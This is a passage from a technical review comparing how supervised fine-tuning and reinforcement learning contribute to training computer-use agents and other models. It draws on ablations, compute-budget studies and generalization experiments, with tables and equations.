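For a web agent, this check would mean running each saved copy several times on a few dozen practice tasks, which takes far less compute than an RL run. Neither Vattikonda and colleagues nor the OpenWebRL team chose their switch points this way, so its value for agents that operate a screen is still untested.

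## Comparisons of computer-use agents with and without each training stage

Reports on new agents include stage ablations more often than sweeps over switch points, which are rare. In a stage ablation, researchers test the same model before training, after SFT alone, after RL alone and after both. They calculate what a stage added by subtracting the score without it from the score with it.

Comparing agents with and without a training stage doesn't show the best way to divide compute between stages, because the versions usually differ in total compute. Suppose 10 units of compute on SFT take an agent to 60% success, and another 10 units on RL take it to 65%. A developer with 20 units doesn't know whether using them all on SFT would also have reached 65%, or whether 5 on SFT and 15 on RL would have reached 70%. Answering even the first question requires an SFT-only run with all 20 units, which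 stage ablations usually omit.

"Before training" is also relative, because agent developers mostly start from released models that have already had a good deal of SFT and often RL. "RL alone" therefore means RL without further SFT.

### Four versions of OS-Helix

*OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested all four versions of a desktop agent, based on Qwen3.5-27B, that can run code as well as click and type. The SFT stage trained the model for one epoch on about 31,000 successful samples of desktop work by Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with 40,000 general samples such as coding and chart reading. The RL stage ran for 1,000 steps in live virtual machines, with rewards from scripted checkers. The scores below are success rates on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition of OSWorld.

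| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 46.50 | 48.20 |
| With SFT | 62.75 | 66.44 |

SFT alone adds 16.25 points, about four fifths of the full improvement. RL adds 1.70 points when applied to the original model and 3.69 when applied after SFT.

RL alone produced a poor result even though the model had successes to learn from. At a success rate of 46.5%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would be all successes or all failures, if every task were equally hard. The choice of tasks may partly explain the result. The team built its RL task pool by running the SFT model and keeping the tasks that were moderately difficult for it, and many of those may have been too hard for a model without SFT. The original model also had to learn when to use code and when to click, which the demonstrations teach directly. An RL-only run with tasks chosen to suit the original model might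 have gained more than 1.70 points.

The 3.69-point gain from adding RL after SFT is less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues resampled the test tasks 100,000 times and report a 95% interval of 0.93 to 8.33 points. That interval is lopsided around the estimate, while the other three in the same table are almost symmetrical, so one end may be a misprint. If the lower end is wrong, the correct interval probably includes zero. The gain is clearer for the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, which rose by 5.56 points, with an interval of 2.24 to 8.97. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

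RL produced a net gain equivalent to about 13 tasks. Roughly 11 of those came from the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code, which together have about 48 tasks. Scores on office software fell slightly.

Which stage helps more also depends on the test. All the desktop training took place on Ubuntu, and on WindowsAgentArena, a Windows benchmark, SFT added only 1.54 points to the original model with code access, while RL added a further 5.92.

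Two side experiments suggest that SFT had already reached diminishing returns on OSWorld-Verified. Training on Claude's trajectories from 800 tasks raised success to 58.77%, achieving three quarters of the gain from the full set of about 5,400 tasks. Removing every sample from the benchmark's nine applications cut the desktop data from 31,000 samples to 17,000 but lowered success only from 62.75% to 62.31%. More demonstrations of the same kind would probably have added little, which favours spending additional compute on RL. However, the team did not test this with a longer SFT run.

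### One budget, two RL methods

A separate OS-Helix experiment compares two RL methods, rather than two splits of compute between imitation and RL, under the same optimization budget. Both runs also started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same data, task sampling and reward.

The standard method was Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. It calculates one importance ratio for a whole training sample by averaging over tokens. If action $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and an average log-ratio of $\bar\delta_k$, the sample's log-ratio is

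$$\log w_{\mathrm{GSPO}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\,\bar\delta_k .$$

Long actions therefore dominate. With two clicks of 25 tokens each and one script of 150, the script has 75% of the weight. The team's alternative, Step-balanced GSPO, gives each of the $K$ actions the same weight:

$$\log w_{\mathrm{step}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar\delta_k .$$

The script's weight falls to a third.

Standard GSPO lowered the agent's success rate from 62.75% to 60.47% and raised the share of code in its actions from 27.9% to 40.0%. The step-balanced version raised success to 66.44% and kept code at 26.1%. The 5.97-point gap between the two methods is larger than the 3.69 points gained by adding step-balanced RL. Yang and colleagues' stage ablation would have shown RL lowering success if they had used standard GSPO, so its result reflects one implementation of RL, not RL in general. A developer who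 moves compute from SFT to a poorly suited RL method may end up with a worse agent.

### A larger gain from RL in GUI-Libra

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that RL improved task completion more than SFT did. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on web and phone tasks and tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in live Android apps. The original model completed 3.5% of them. Ordinary SFT raised this to 5.2%, and action-aware SFT, a modified form, to 13.0%. RL then raised it to 25.2%.

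When demonstrations contain long written reasoning, most of the training signal goes to the reasoning and little to the click. Action-aware SFT addresses this by mixing in examples with the reasoning removed, doubling the weight on action tokens and quadrupling the weight on click coordinates. It raised the score by 7.8 points more than ordinary SFT did on the same demonstrations, so the apparent value of the imitation stage depends heavily on how developers run it.

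The scores correspond to 15 of 115 tasks completed before RL and 29 after. If the two tests are treated as independent, the 12.2-point gain is about 2.4 times its standard error. The gain also depends a good deal on the strength of the penalty for straying from the SFT model. Of the four strengths tried, the best gave 25.2% and the others gave between 20.0% and 21.7%. If the researchers chose the best one by its AndroidWorld score, the 12.2-point figure somewhat overstates the benefit of RL.

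As in GUI Exploration Lab, the model proposed eight actions for each recorded screen during RL and never continued from its own choices. It earned most of its reward for matching the recorded action. All 40,000 RL steps came from the 81,000 it had already imitated. The improvement therefore can't be explained by practice at recovering from its own mistakes, the usual argument for RL. Better-balanced data might explain some of it, because the researchers selected the 40,000 steps to include fewer opening screens and a smaller share of phone tasks. More SFT on those steps would have tested this and brought the two versions closer in compute.

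An agent without action-aware SFT reached 20.9% after RL. It is unclear from the results table whether that agent had ordinary SFT first. If it did, RL added 15.7 points, and if it had no SFT, RL added 17.4. Either gain is far above the 1.70 points that RL alone added in OS-Helix.

The starting models may account for some of this contrast. On AndroidWorld, the full GUI-Libra recipe added about 22 points to each of two older Qwen2.5 models, but only 15.6 and 12.2 to two newer Qwen3 models that began with much higher scores. The newer models also gained less on single-step tests, which Yang and colleagues attribute to Qwen3's more extensive earlier training, especially RL for reasoning.

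### Does better imitation leave RL less to fix?

In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, which introduced the GroundCUA dataset, RL added little after strong SFT. It raised the average score across five tests of click accuracy from 66.4 to 68.4 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 69.2 to 70.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger rise mentioned earlier, from 58.2 to 62.1, was the smaller model's gain on one of these tests, UI-Vision, which covers much the same software as the training data.

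One reason is that there was little RL. The SFT stage made two passes over 700,000 instructions, while the RL stage made one pass over 10,000, with eight answers to each. If answers are equally long in both stages and generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, RL used about 8% as much compute as training the student in SFT.

The authors' explanation is that good demonstrations leave fewer errors for RL to correct, and they found that RL helped models trained on other datasets more. They trained five copies of the 3-billion-parameter model with SFT, each on 100,000 samples from a different dataset, including GroundCUA, and then gave every copy the same RL training on 10,000 GroundCUA examples. Copies that were stronger after SFT generally gained less from RL.

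That fits their explanation, but the novelty of the RL data could also explain it. The RL stage gave four of the models a new source of carefully labelled desktop screens, while the fifth, the GroundCUA model, had already trained on that source during SFT. Repeating the experiment with RL data from one of the other datasets would distinguish between the two explanations. If strong SFT explains the pattern, the GroundCUA model should still gain least, but if new data does, the smallest gain should move to the model whose SFT and RL data match. Part of the correlation also arises because gain is the final score minus the initial one, so a model whose initial score was low by chance will tend to show a larger gain.

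The errors that remained after SFT were fewer, but they also seem to have been harder for RL to correct. After SFT, the 3-billion-parameter model still missed about 34% of its targets, and RL corrected only 6% of those misses. RL on the original model with 10,000 GroundCUA examples raised its average from 43.1 to 52.8, which removed 17% of its misses. The comparison is rough because that run had two passes and a simpler reward, but if SFT had only reduced the number of errors, RL should have corrected a similar share of those that remained.

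In the paper, running RL on the SFT model's mistakes on its own training data produced a modest improvement, because many of the "mistakes" were examples with several valid answers or inconsistent labels. Other errors look more fixable, because over half of the misses on the training data landed only slightly outside the target.

The explanation doesn't apply to OS-Helix, where RL corrected about 3% of the original model's failures and 10% of the SFT model's. Desktop tasks require many skills in sequence, whereas a click test requires only one, which the original model partly has. SFT may supply the skills the original model lacks for desktop tasks, allowing RL to improve the rest.

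GroundCUA's results also allow a rough comparison at equal compute. Two passes of SFT over 100,000 examples take about as much student compute as the RL run that sampled 160,000 answers from the original model. SFT averaged 57.2 and RL 52.8. Without UI-Vision, SFT's lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.8. But SFT needed ten times as many labelled examples, so a laboratory short of annotators might still choose RL. These scores measure only whether the model clicks the right element. The researchers tested the finished 3-billion-parameter model on whole OSWorld tasks, with OpenAI's o3 doing the planning, but did not report the SFT version's results on those tasks.

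### Large systems that repeat the stages

*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) describes a much larger system trained with several rounds of SFT and RL. The model has 397 billion parameters, with 17 billion active per token. It takes only screenshots as input and acts through a mouse and keyboard.

After each round, the developers look for tasks the agent still fails and applications where it is weak. They then train a new SFT model on new demonstrations from people and updated teacher models. Every SFT run starts from the same earlier checkpoint rather than from the previous round's final agent, so one round improves the next only through the data. The developers give the new SFT model eight attempts at each candidate task and run RL on the tasks it solves between one and seven times.

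In the final round, the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 before RL to a peak of 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 by update 1,000. The developers kept the version from update 800. Its gain of 3.6 points is close to the one in OS-Helix, although this score gives partial credit and choosing the best checkpoint slightly favours RL.

*Qwen-CUA* reports its RL compute in unusual detail. Training used 512 Nvidia H200 processors for about five days, or roughly 61,440 processor-hours. At an assumed and fairly low average of $10^{14}$ useful operations per second per processor, the total would be about 22,000 exaFLOPs, thousands of times what the ServiceNow agents needed to match pure SFT on MiniWoB++. The paper describes where the SFT data came from but not how much compute SFT took, so the split between SFT and RL compute remains unknown.

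Repeating the stages also makes the split harder to define. Eight trial attempts at each of Qwen-CUA's roughly 40,000 tasks would add up to about 320,000 rollouts before RL begins, and one could reasonably count them as part of RL or of neither stage. RL in an early round also influences which demonstrations the developers collect for the next, so some of its benefit comes through SFT. The final round's RL gain therefore understates RL's contribution to the finished agent, by an amount nobody has measured.

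ComputerRL, an agent by Lai and colleagues, alternates online RL with SFT to counter entropy collapse, according to a summary by Yang, Jin and colleagues. This is the same loss of variety that long SFT caused in *When RL Fails after SFT*. SFT can restore variety only if its data are more varied than what the model currently produces. A developer following this approach has to decide when to return to SFT as well as when to switch to RL.

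The gains in the table are percentage points on each system's own test, so their sizes are not comparable between rows.

| System and test | Base model | SFT data | RL amount | Gain from SFT | Further gain from RL | Compute matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Helix, OSWorld-Verified | Qwen3.5-27B | 31,000 desktop and 40,000 general samples | 1,000 steps | 16.3 | 3.7 | No |
| GUI-Libra, AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81,000 recorded steps | 40,000 recorded steps | 9.5 | 12.2 | No |
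| GroundCUA, five click tests | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 700,000 instructions | 10,000 instructions | 23.3 | 2.0 | No |
| Qwen-CUA, held-out tasks | Qwen, 397B | Human and teacher demonstrations | 1,000 updates, best at 800 | – | 3.6 | No |

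## Mathematical models and fixed-budget studies from other tasks

The evidence in this section comes from a mathematical model of training and from language models that solve mathematics problems, summarize text or predict what proteins do, not from computer-use agents. Attempts at these tasks need no browser or virtual machine, so researchers can fix a budget and try many ways of splitting it, which is rarely practical with desktop agents.

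### A model small enough to solve

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) reduces pretraining, SFT and RL to a few equations. The data are random vectors with a large number of coordinates, $D$. The vectors vary strongly in some directions, and the right answers depend only on those. They vary less in the remaining directions, which carry only noise.

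Pretraining uses $N$ unlabelled vectors to learn which directions to keep. With few vectors, it keeps some noise and loses some signal. The ratio $\alpha=N/D$ therefore measures how good the pretraining is. Later stages can't change the learned features.

The fine-tuning task is an episode of $T$ yes-or-no decisions. The student, a single-layer network, takes a weighted sum of the features and answers according to its sign. A fixed teacher with access to the full signal defines the right answers. In SFT, the student gets a label for every decision and adjusts its weights $w$ whenever its answer $y_t$ differs from the label $\ell_t$. Each label is wrong with probability $q$. In RL, the student learns only whether the whole episode was correct:

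$$\Delta w_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\frac{\eta}{T\sqrt{D}}\sum_{t:\,y_t\neq \ell_t} y_t\tilde{x}_t ,\qquad \Delta w_{\mathrm{RL}}=\frac{\eta}{T\sqrt{D}}\,R\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\tilde{x}_t .$$

Here $\tilde{x}_t$ is the input after pretraining has filtered it, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $R$ is 1 if all $T$ decisions are right and 0 otherwise, so an episode with any mistake produces no update. This makes the model's RL closer to rejection fine-tuning than to GRPO, which also uses failed episodes.

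An untrained student gets each decision right half the time, so it gets all six right and earns a reward in one episode out of 64. The share of rewarded episodes rises to 12% at 70% accuracy per decision and to 53% at 90%. RL therefore starts with a long plateau and then speeds up, while SFT starts correcting errors at once. Patel and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real language model, OLMo-2 1B, on school mathematics problems. Over three seeds, RL without SFT stayed near zero at first, and RL after SFT improved faster.

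The budget constraint is

$$5M\alpha+T(\xi_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\xi_{\mathrm{RL}})\le B,$$

where $M$ is the number of pretraining updates and each $\xi$ is the length of a fine-tuning stage, in units of $D$ episodes. The allocation experiments use $M=1{,}000$ and $T=6$. With a budget of 50,000, pretraining at $\alpha=4$ costs 20,000 and leaves enough for 5,000 units of fine-tuning. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 would take away 833 of those units. An SFT episode and an RL episode cost the same, and labels are free.

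### What the model predicts

SFT alone beats RL alone at small budgets, because RL uses most of a small budget on episodes that earn no reward. At larger budgets, RL alone overtakes SFT alone if the labels are noisy. If 30% of labels are wrong and the student is already right 90% of the time, it will disagree with the label on 34 of every 100 decisions. The student is right in 27 of those 34 cases, so about four fifths of the corrections make it worse. In the mathematical model, the reward is always correct, so RL avoids this problem, and its best share of a fixed budget rises as labels get noisier. Combining SFT and RL beats using either alone throughout the range of limited budgets that Patel and colleagues tested.

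With pretraining held fixed, a larger fine-tuning budget shifts the best split towards SFT. In the model, a longer warm start shortens the plateau and lowers the error at which RL levels off. A student with a small RL budget stops training long before it reaches that level, so lowering it makes little difference. The lower final error appears in calculations that hold the length of the weight vector fixed and choose the best learning rate at every moment, and it may not appear with an ordinary training schedule.

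Patel and colleagues found by numerical search that better pretraining increases the share of training compute that should go to RL. The likely reason is again the plateau. With better features, the student needs less SFT to reach a given accuracy, and the chance of a reward rises steeply with accuracy. Raising accuracy per decision from 70% to 80% increases the share of rewarded episodes from 12% to 26%.

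When the same budget must also cover pretraining, pretraining takes the largest share. RL's share first rises with the total budget and then falls. A turning point is plausible because a larger budget allows both better pretraining, which favours RL, and longer fine-tuning, which favours SFT.

A more lenient reward can replace part of the warm start. If the student earns a reward for getting at least five of the six decisions right, it initially learns five times as fast, but it improves more slowly in the long run because the reward also reinforces the wrong decision in episodes with one mistake.

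The model leaves out memorization of demonstrations, the main way SFT is supposed to do harm, because the student sees fresh data at every step. Its prediction that more SFT helps later RL therefore doesn't apply to an agent trained repeatedly on the same few hundred trajectories. The decisions in an episode are also independent in the model, whereas one wrong click by a computer-use agent changes every screen that follows.

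### Splitting an annotation budget

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of annotated examples instead of compute. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness. Budgets went up to 15,000 examples, and SFT received 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them.

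Most runs used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for the second stage. DPO trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and the model doesn't generate its own answers during training. A set of runs on Llama models used GRPO and gave similar but noisier results.

They looked for a region of acceptable splits rather than a single best one. If $S(r)$ is the score when a share $r$ of the budget goes to SFT, the region for a tolerance $\tau$ is

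$$\mathcal{R}_\tau=\Big\{r:\ S(r)\ge(1-\tau)\max_{r'}S(r')\Big\}.$$

At a tolerance of 10%, the region covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks, for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

A 10% tolerance is generous for computer-use research. The full OS-Helix agent succeeded on 66.4% of its desktop tasks, so any score above 59.8% would count as near-optimal. That includes the version trained without RL, which scored 62.75%, even though the RL stage was meant to provide the 3.7-point gain.

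The region generally gets wider as models get larger, partly because larger models score higher and a 10% tolerance allows a bigger drop from a higher score. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that large models are less sensitive to the split.

The range of near-optimal ratios transferred reliably from small models to large ones, but the single best ratio did not, especially in the Qwen2.5 family. The paper therefore recommends testing five splits on the smallest model in a family and using the midpoint of its near-optimal range for the large one. In the paper's runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gave an acceptable split in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at 10%.

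At the looser tolerance, an even split might do nearly as well as the procedure, without any small-model experiments. Any unbroken region that covers more than half the range from 0 to 1 must contain 0.5, so an even split would often have been acceptable. The procedure is more useful at tolerances of 5% or less, where the regions are narrower.

Wang and colleagues also varied the price of a demonstration from one to ten times the price of a preference pair. At a ratio of ten, with pairs at $0.001 each, a $10 budget split evenly between the two stages buys 500 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. The range of near-optimal splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, so the exact split mattered less. These comparisons excluded training without SFT, which had consistently done worse. They focused on mathematics and used DPO as the second stage.

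An earlier annotation study by Raghavendra and colleagues, as Wang and colleagues summarize it, found that SFT did best when data were scarce and that preference training did relatively better as the budget grew. In the analytical model, SFT alone also beats RL alone at small budgets, but the balance shifts towards SFT as the fine-tuning budget increases. The two budgets differ, though, because the model assumes that fresh labelled data are free and unlimited, while an annotation budget limits how much can be collected.

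Leaving out compute is reasonable for the tasks in this study because training costs at most about $0.0003 per example, while a human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00. But for web agents, a budget that counted only annotations would make RL look almost free. In OpenWebRL, the judge model alone cost about 1.3 cents per call, excluding processor time.

### Twenty thousand protein examples

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, divided a fixed set of 20,000 examples between SFT and GRPO. The model receives a numerical representation of a protein and text about its species and structure, and has to list the protein's functions. Its F1 score combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that it lists. The out-of-domain test uses proteins from two species absent from training.

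| Share of examples for SFT | In-domain F1 | Out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 20% | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 40% | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 60% | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| 80% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| 100% | 0.277 | 0.318 |

Every mixed split beats both extremes by a wide margin, and 20% SFT scores highest. The order among the mixed splits is less certain. A 50% share scores higher than 40% on both tests, which breaks the downward trend and suggests that chance can move a score by 0.01 or 0.02. The protein experiments used one seed, so the difference between 20% and 25% is probably meaningless.

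The results at the two ends of the table need separate explanations. In the run with no SFT, the researchers trained all 4 billion parameters. In the warm-started runs, they trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and the layer that feeds in the protein data. Some of the gap between 0.771 and 0.947 may come from this difference in which parameters were trained rather than from the missing SFT.

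At the other end, replacing 4,000 SFT examples with RL raises in-domain F1 from 0.277 to 0.882. RL rewards the model on the same F1 measure as the test, while SFT trains it to reproduce written answers. Fesser and colleagues also note that their 4-billion-parameter model can get stuck in its reasoning and never give a final answer. Much of this gain may therefore come from RL teaching the model to finish and to answer in a form that scores. An agent that can already end its tasks properly would gain less this way.

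The species test was apparently no harder than the in-domain test, since the model scored higher on it at every split. A second experiment is more informative about unfamiliar data. Fesser and colleagues trained smaller models for eight epochs on DNA and RNA tasks and varied how many of those epochs were SFT rather than RL. Accuracy on unfamiliar diseases or biological pathways was highest with one to three epochs of SFT. On the RNA task, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 77.7% on an unfamiliar disease after one epoch of SFT and seven of RL, compared with 56.8% after eight epochs of SFT. On familiar diseases, SFT alone scored higher, at 86.1% compared with 81.9% for the mixture.

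An epoch of RL takes more compute than an epoch of SFT because the model writes eight answers to each question during RL. The mixtures with a lot of RL therefore used more compute, and a comparison at equal compute would probably favour somewhat more SFT.

### Training SFT to saturation

Demonstrations are plentiful in mathematics, and *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using a great many of them before RL. Ding, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then ran RL from checkpoints saved along the way.

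Their analysis puts a number on the idea that SFT can reduce a model's capacity to improve under RL. Let $S(x)$ be the model's score after an amount $x$ of SFT compute, and let $A(x)$ be the score it would approach if RL continued forever from that point. The model's plasticity is

$$\mathrm{PL}(x)=A(x)-S(x).$$

They estimate the ceiling, $A(x)$, by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results of a finite RL run. A fall in this ceiling, rather than in plasticity alone, would show that SFT has done damage.

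They decide when to switch by tracking validation loss, the SFT loss on held-out demonstrations. SFT is in its stable regime while this loss is within 2% of its minimum. Once the loss is more than 2% above the minimum, the model is overfitting mildly, and at 10% severely.

With the largest dataset, switching to RL after 69.8 exaFLOPs of SFT gave a ceiling of 80.7 points, while switching after 698.4 exaFLOPs, in the stable regime, gave 84.0. Switching in the stable regime gave the highest ceiling on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a set of 102,000 easy problems, switching during mild overfitting gave the highest ceiling. When SFT on that set continued to 335.9 exaFLOPs, the model overfit severely, and both plasticity and the ceiling dropped sharply.

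Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, using the best score within 200 RL steps instead of an estimated ceiling. The best early switch reached 65.5 and the best stable-regime switch reached 70.4. This evidence is firmer because it doesn't depend on extrapolation, but the later switch used three times as much SFT compute.

These experiments also test the analytical model's prediction that SFT alone does best at small budgets. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL alone reached about 71.5 points within 25 exaFLOPs, and SFT alone overtook it only later. With Llama 3.2 3B, RL alone raised the score only from 2.1 to 3.0. The analytical model's mechanism can explain both results, because Qwen2.5-7B could already solve many of the problems and had no long plateau to get through. The early advantage of SFT depends on how often the starting model succeeds.

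### Why the best SFT score can mislead

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that the model with the best score after SFT often isn't the best after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B, a straight-line fit from the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

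Repetition was one cause. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model scored higher after eight epochs of SFT than after two, but the eight-epoch version scored lower after RL. Easy data was another cause. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly but prepared the model poorly for RL. The quick gains apparently came because those solutions resembled what the model would have written anyway.

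Most kinds of SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B before RL but left it worse after RL than if RL had started from the base model. SFT on the longest solutions was an exception. Moderate repetition also helped, as two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. The first is validation loss, which starts to climb when a model overfits even while its test score is still improving. The second is pass@64, the success rate when any one of 64 attempts is enough. If $m$ of $n$ attempts at a problem succeed, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

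$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

One success in eight attempts gives a pass@4 of 0.5. Pass@64 suits this purpose because GRPO mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones.

The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the final score after RL, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order.

| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama, same data source | Mistral, same data source | Llama, different data selections | Mistral, different data selections |
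|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Each column is based on only 10 to 17 models. Kang and colleagues also ran RL at least four times for each recipe and kept the best result, so the predictors estimate the best of several runs rather than a typical run.

They did not use validation loss to compare data selections, because each selection had its own validation examples and the losses weren't comparable. Ding and colleagues had one shared validation set of 199 problems, and the lowest loss reached on it during SFT predicted the final ceiling across datasets, with a correlation of −0.92.

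### Where the disagreement comes from

The two mathematics studies disagree less than their main recommendations suggest. Ding and colleagues recommend stopping SFT when validation loss has levelled off, and Kang and colleagues treat a rise in that loss as a warning. Both would reject a model that had memorized a small dataset through repeated training. The advice to train SFT to saturation conflicts more sharply with the ServiceNow study and GUI Exploration Lab, where switching to RL early worked best.

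Data size probably explains much of the difference. With 889,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B was still in the stable regime after 698.4 exaFLOPs, but with 102,000 easy examples it was severely overfitted after half that compute. The same amount of SFT can therefore be too little for one dataset and far too much for another. The agent studies used far fewer demonstrations, so their models could reach the harmful stage sooner. The OpenWebRL result fits this explanation less well, because its heaviest warm start also had the most demonstrations.

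"Early" also refers to very different amounts of training in different studies. Ding and colleagues consider a switch at 69.8 exaFLOPs premature, but that is more than six times the compute of the pure SFT run in the ServiceNow study on MiniWoB++, even though the ServiceNow figure includes the teacher's compute. A switch can come after a lot of compute and still be early relative to validation loss. The agent studies mostly report epochs or compute, so it isn't clear which loss regime their best switch points fall in.

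The compute needed to produce demonstrations matters when the training budget is fixed. Ding and colleagues drew on existing collections of DeepSeek-R1 solutions, while the ServiceNow study counts new work by the teacher in every SFT epoch, so long SFT appears to use much more compute in the ServiceNow study. This difference doesn't explain the result in GUI Exploration Lab, where more SFT led to lower reward regardless of how its compute was counted.

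The studies also differ in what they maximize. A ceiling is the score approached with unlimited RL, so a developer aiming for the highest ceiling gives up nothing by doing more SFT. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of RL after the early switch would bring the mathematics model above 80.7, so a developer with a very large compute budget should switch late. A developer with 200 exaFLOPs in total doesn't have enough compute to reach the late switch, and needs to know which switch point gives the best score once the remaining compute is used up, which the estimated ceilings don't show.

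### What carries over to agents

The plateau is the finding most likely to apply to web and computer-use agents, because it follows from giving a reward only at the end. Suppose a web task takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the agent makes attempts in groups of eight. An agent with 70% accuracy per step would complete 3% of its attempts, and only about 20% of groups would contain a success. That share would rise to 60% at 80% accuracy and 97% at 90% accuracy. On these assumptions, longer tasks need more SFT before RL can start. The figures are pessimistic because real agents can sometimes recover from a wrong click, but the ServiceNow agents trained by RL alone struggled on WorkArena in the way this calculation suggests.

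The exact proportions shouldn't carry over to agents. The 20% in the protein study is a share of examples, and the splits in the annotation study are shares of examples or money. Converting either to a share of compute requires knowing how long the attempts are and how many the model makes. The overall pattern, in which performance varies little across intermediate splits and drops steeply near the extremes, may be more general, since it appears in the protein results and is consistent with the annotation study. If agents behave the same way, developers should give both stages a meaningful share of compute and skip a fine search between 30% and 40%.

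Validation loss is easy to track for agents, but like SFT, it covers only the screens the expert visited. Pass@$k$ tests the agent on the screens its own actions lead to, but it is resource-intensive when each attempt needs a live website. Kang and colleagues made 256 attempts per problem. At that rate, a developer with 30 practice tasks would need 7,680 attempts for each checkpoint and 38,400 for five checkpoints, close to the 43,200 that the judge scored in a typical OpenWebRL training run. A smaller $k$ would need far fewer attempts, but the correlations that Kang and colleagues report are for 64 attempts.

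## Tests on tasks, applications and environments absent from training

A common argument for giving RL a larger share of training is that it prepares a model better for unfamiliar situations. The paper that gave this view its slogan, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), tested a vision-language model on a card game and street navigation.

### Card values and street directions

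In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that combines their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar version. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It learned to answer with compass commands such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the new rule each time, so the model had all the information it needed.

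Every run started from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and continued with either SFT or RL, using equal compute. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised per-step accuracy under the new commands from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further SFT lowered it to 1.3%. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the success rate with the new values from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

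Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. After training on routes in New York, the RL model improved from 16.7% to 77.8% on routes in other cities, and the SFT model fell to 11.1%.

These results favour using RL after SFT rather than on its own. RL applied directly to the original model produced no improvement, because the model's long, rambling answers earned no usable reward. RL also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a heavily over-trained SFT checkpoint.

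Part of the advantage came from practice with feedback, in which the model could revise its answer after a checker responded. RL improved success on unfamiliar card values by 5.99 points with ten rounds, but by only 0.48 points with one. Web agents get a new page after every action, so they are closer to the ten-round condition.

### Models that ignore an instruction that never changes

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the SFT failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They suspected that the models retained the ability to solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, which were identical in every training example.

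In one test, the prompt instructed a Qwen model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to answer with numbers, but the checker accepted only the words used in training, "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model succeeded 93% of the time. When the checker accepted only numbers, the model never succeeded. It could still solve the puzzle, but kept using the commands it had learned.

Varying the command names across training examples largely fixed the problem. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations also helped on harder puzzles. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban, in percent.

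| Training | Familiar commands | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed commands | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by RL, so this result doesn't show that SFT can work without RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. A Llama model trained by RL solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles, so its poor results on unfamiliar ones partly reflect unsuccessful training.

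The experiment gives a more specific explanation of the original result. A web agent that always sees the same list of commands during SFT could fail in the same way when a new browser tool uses different names for them. Varying those names in the demonstrations would take almost no extra compute.

### Does RL add ability or restore it?

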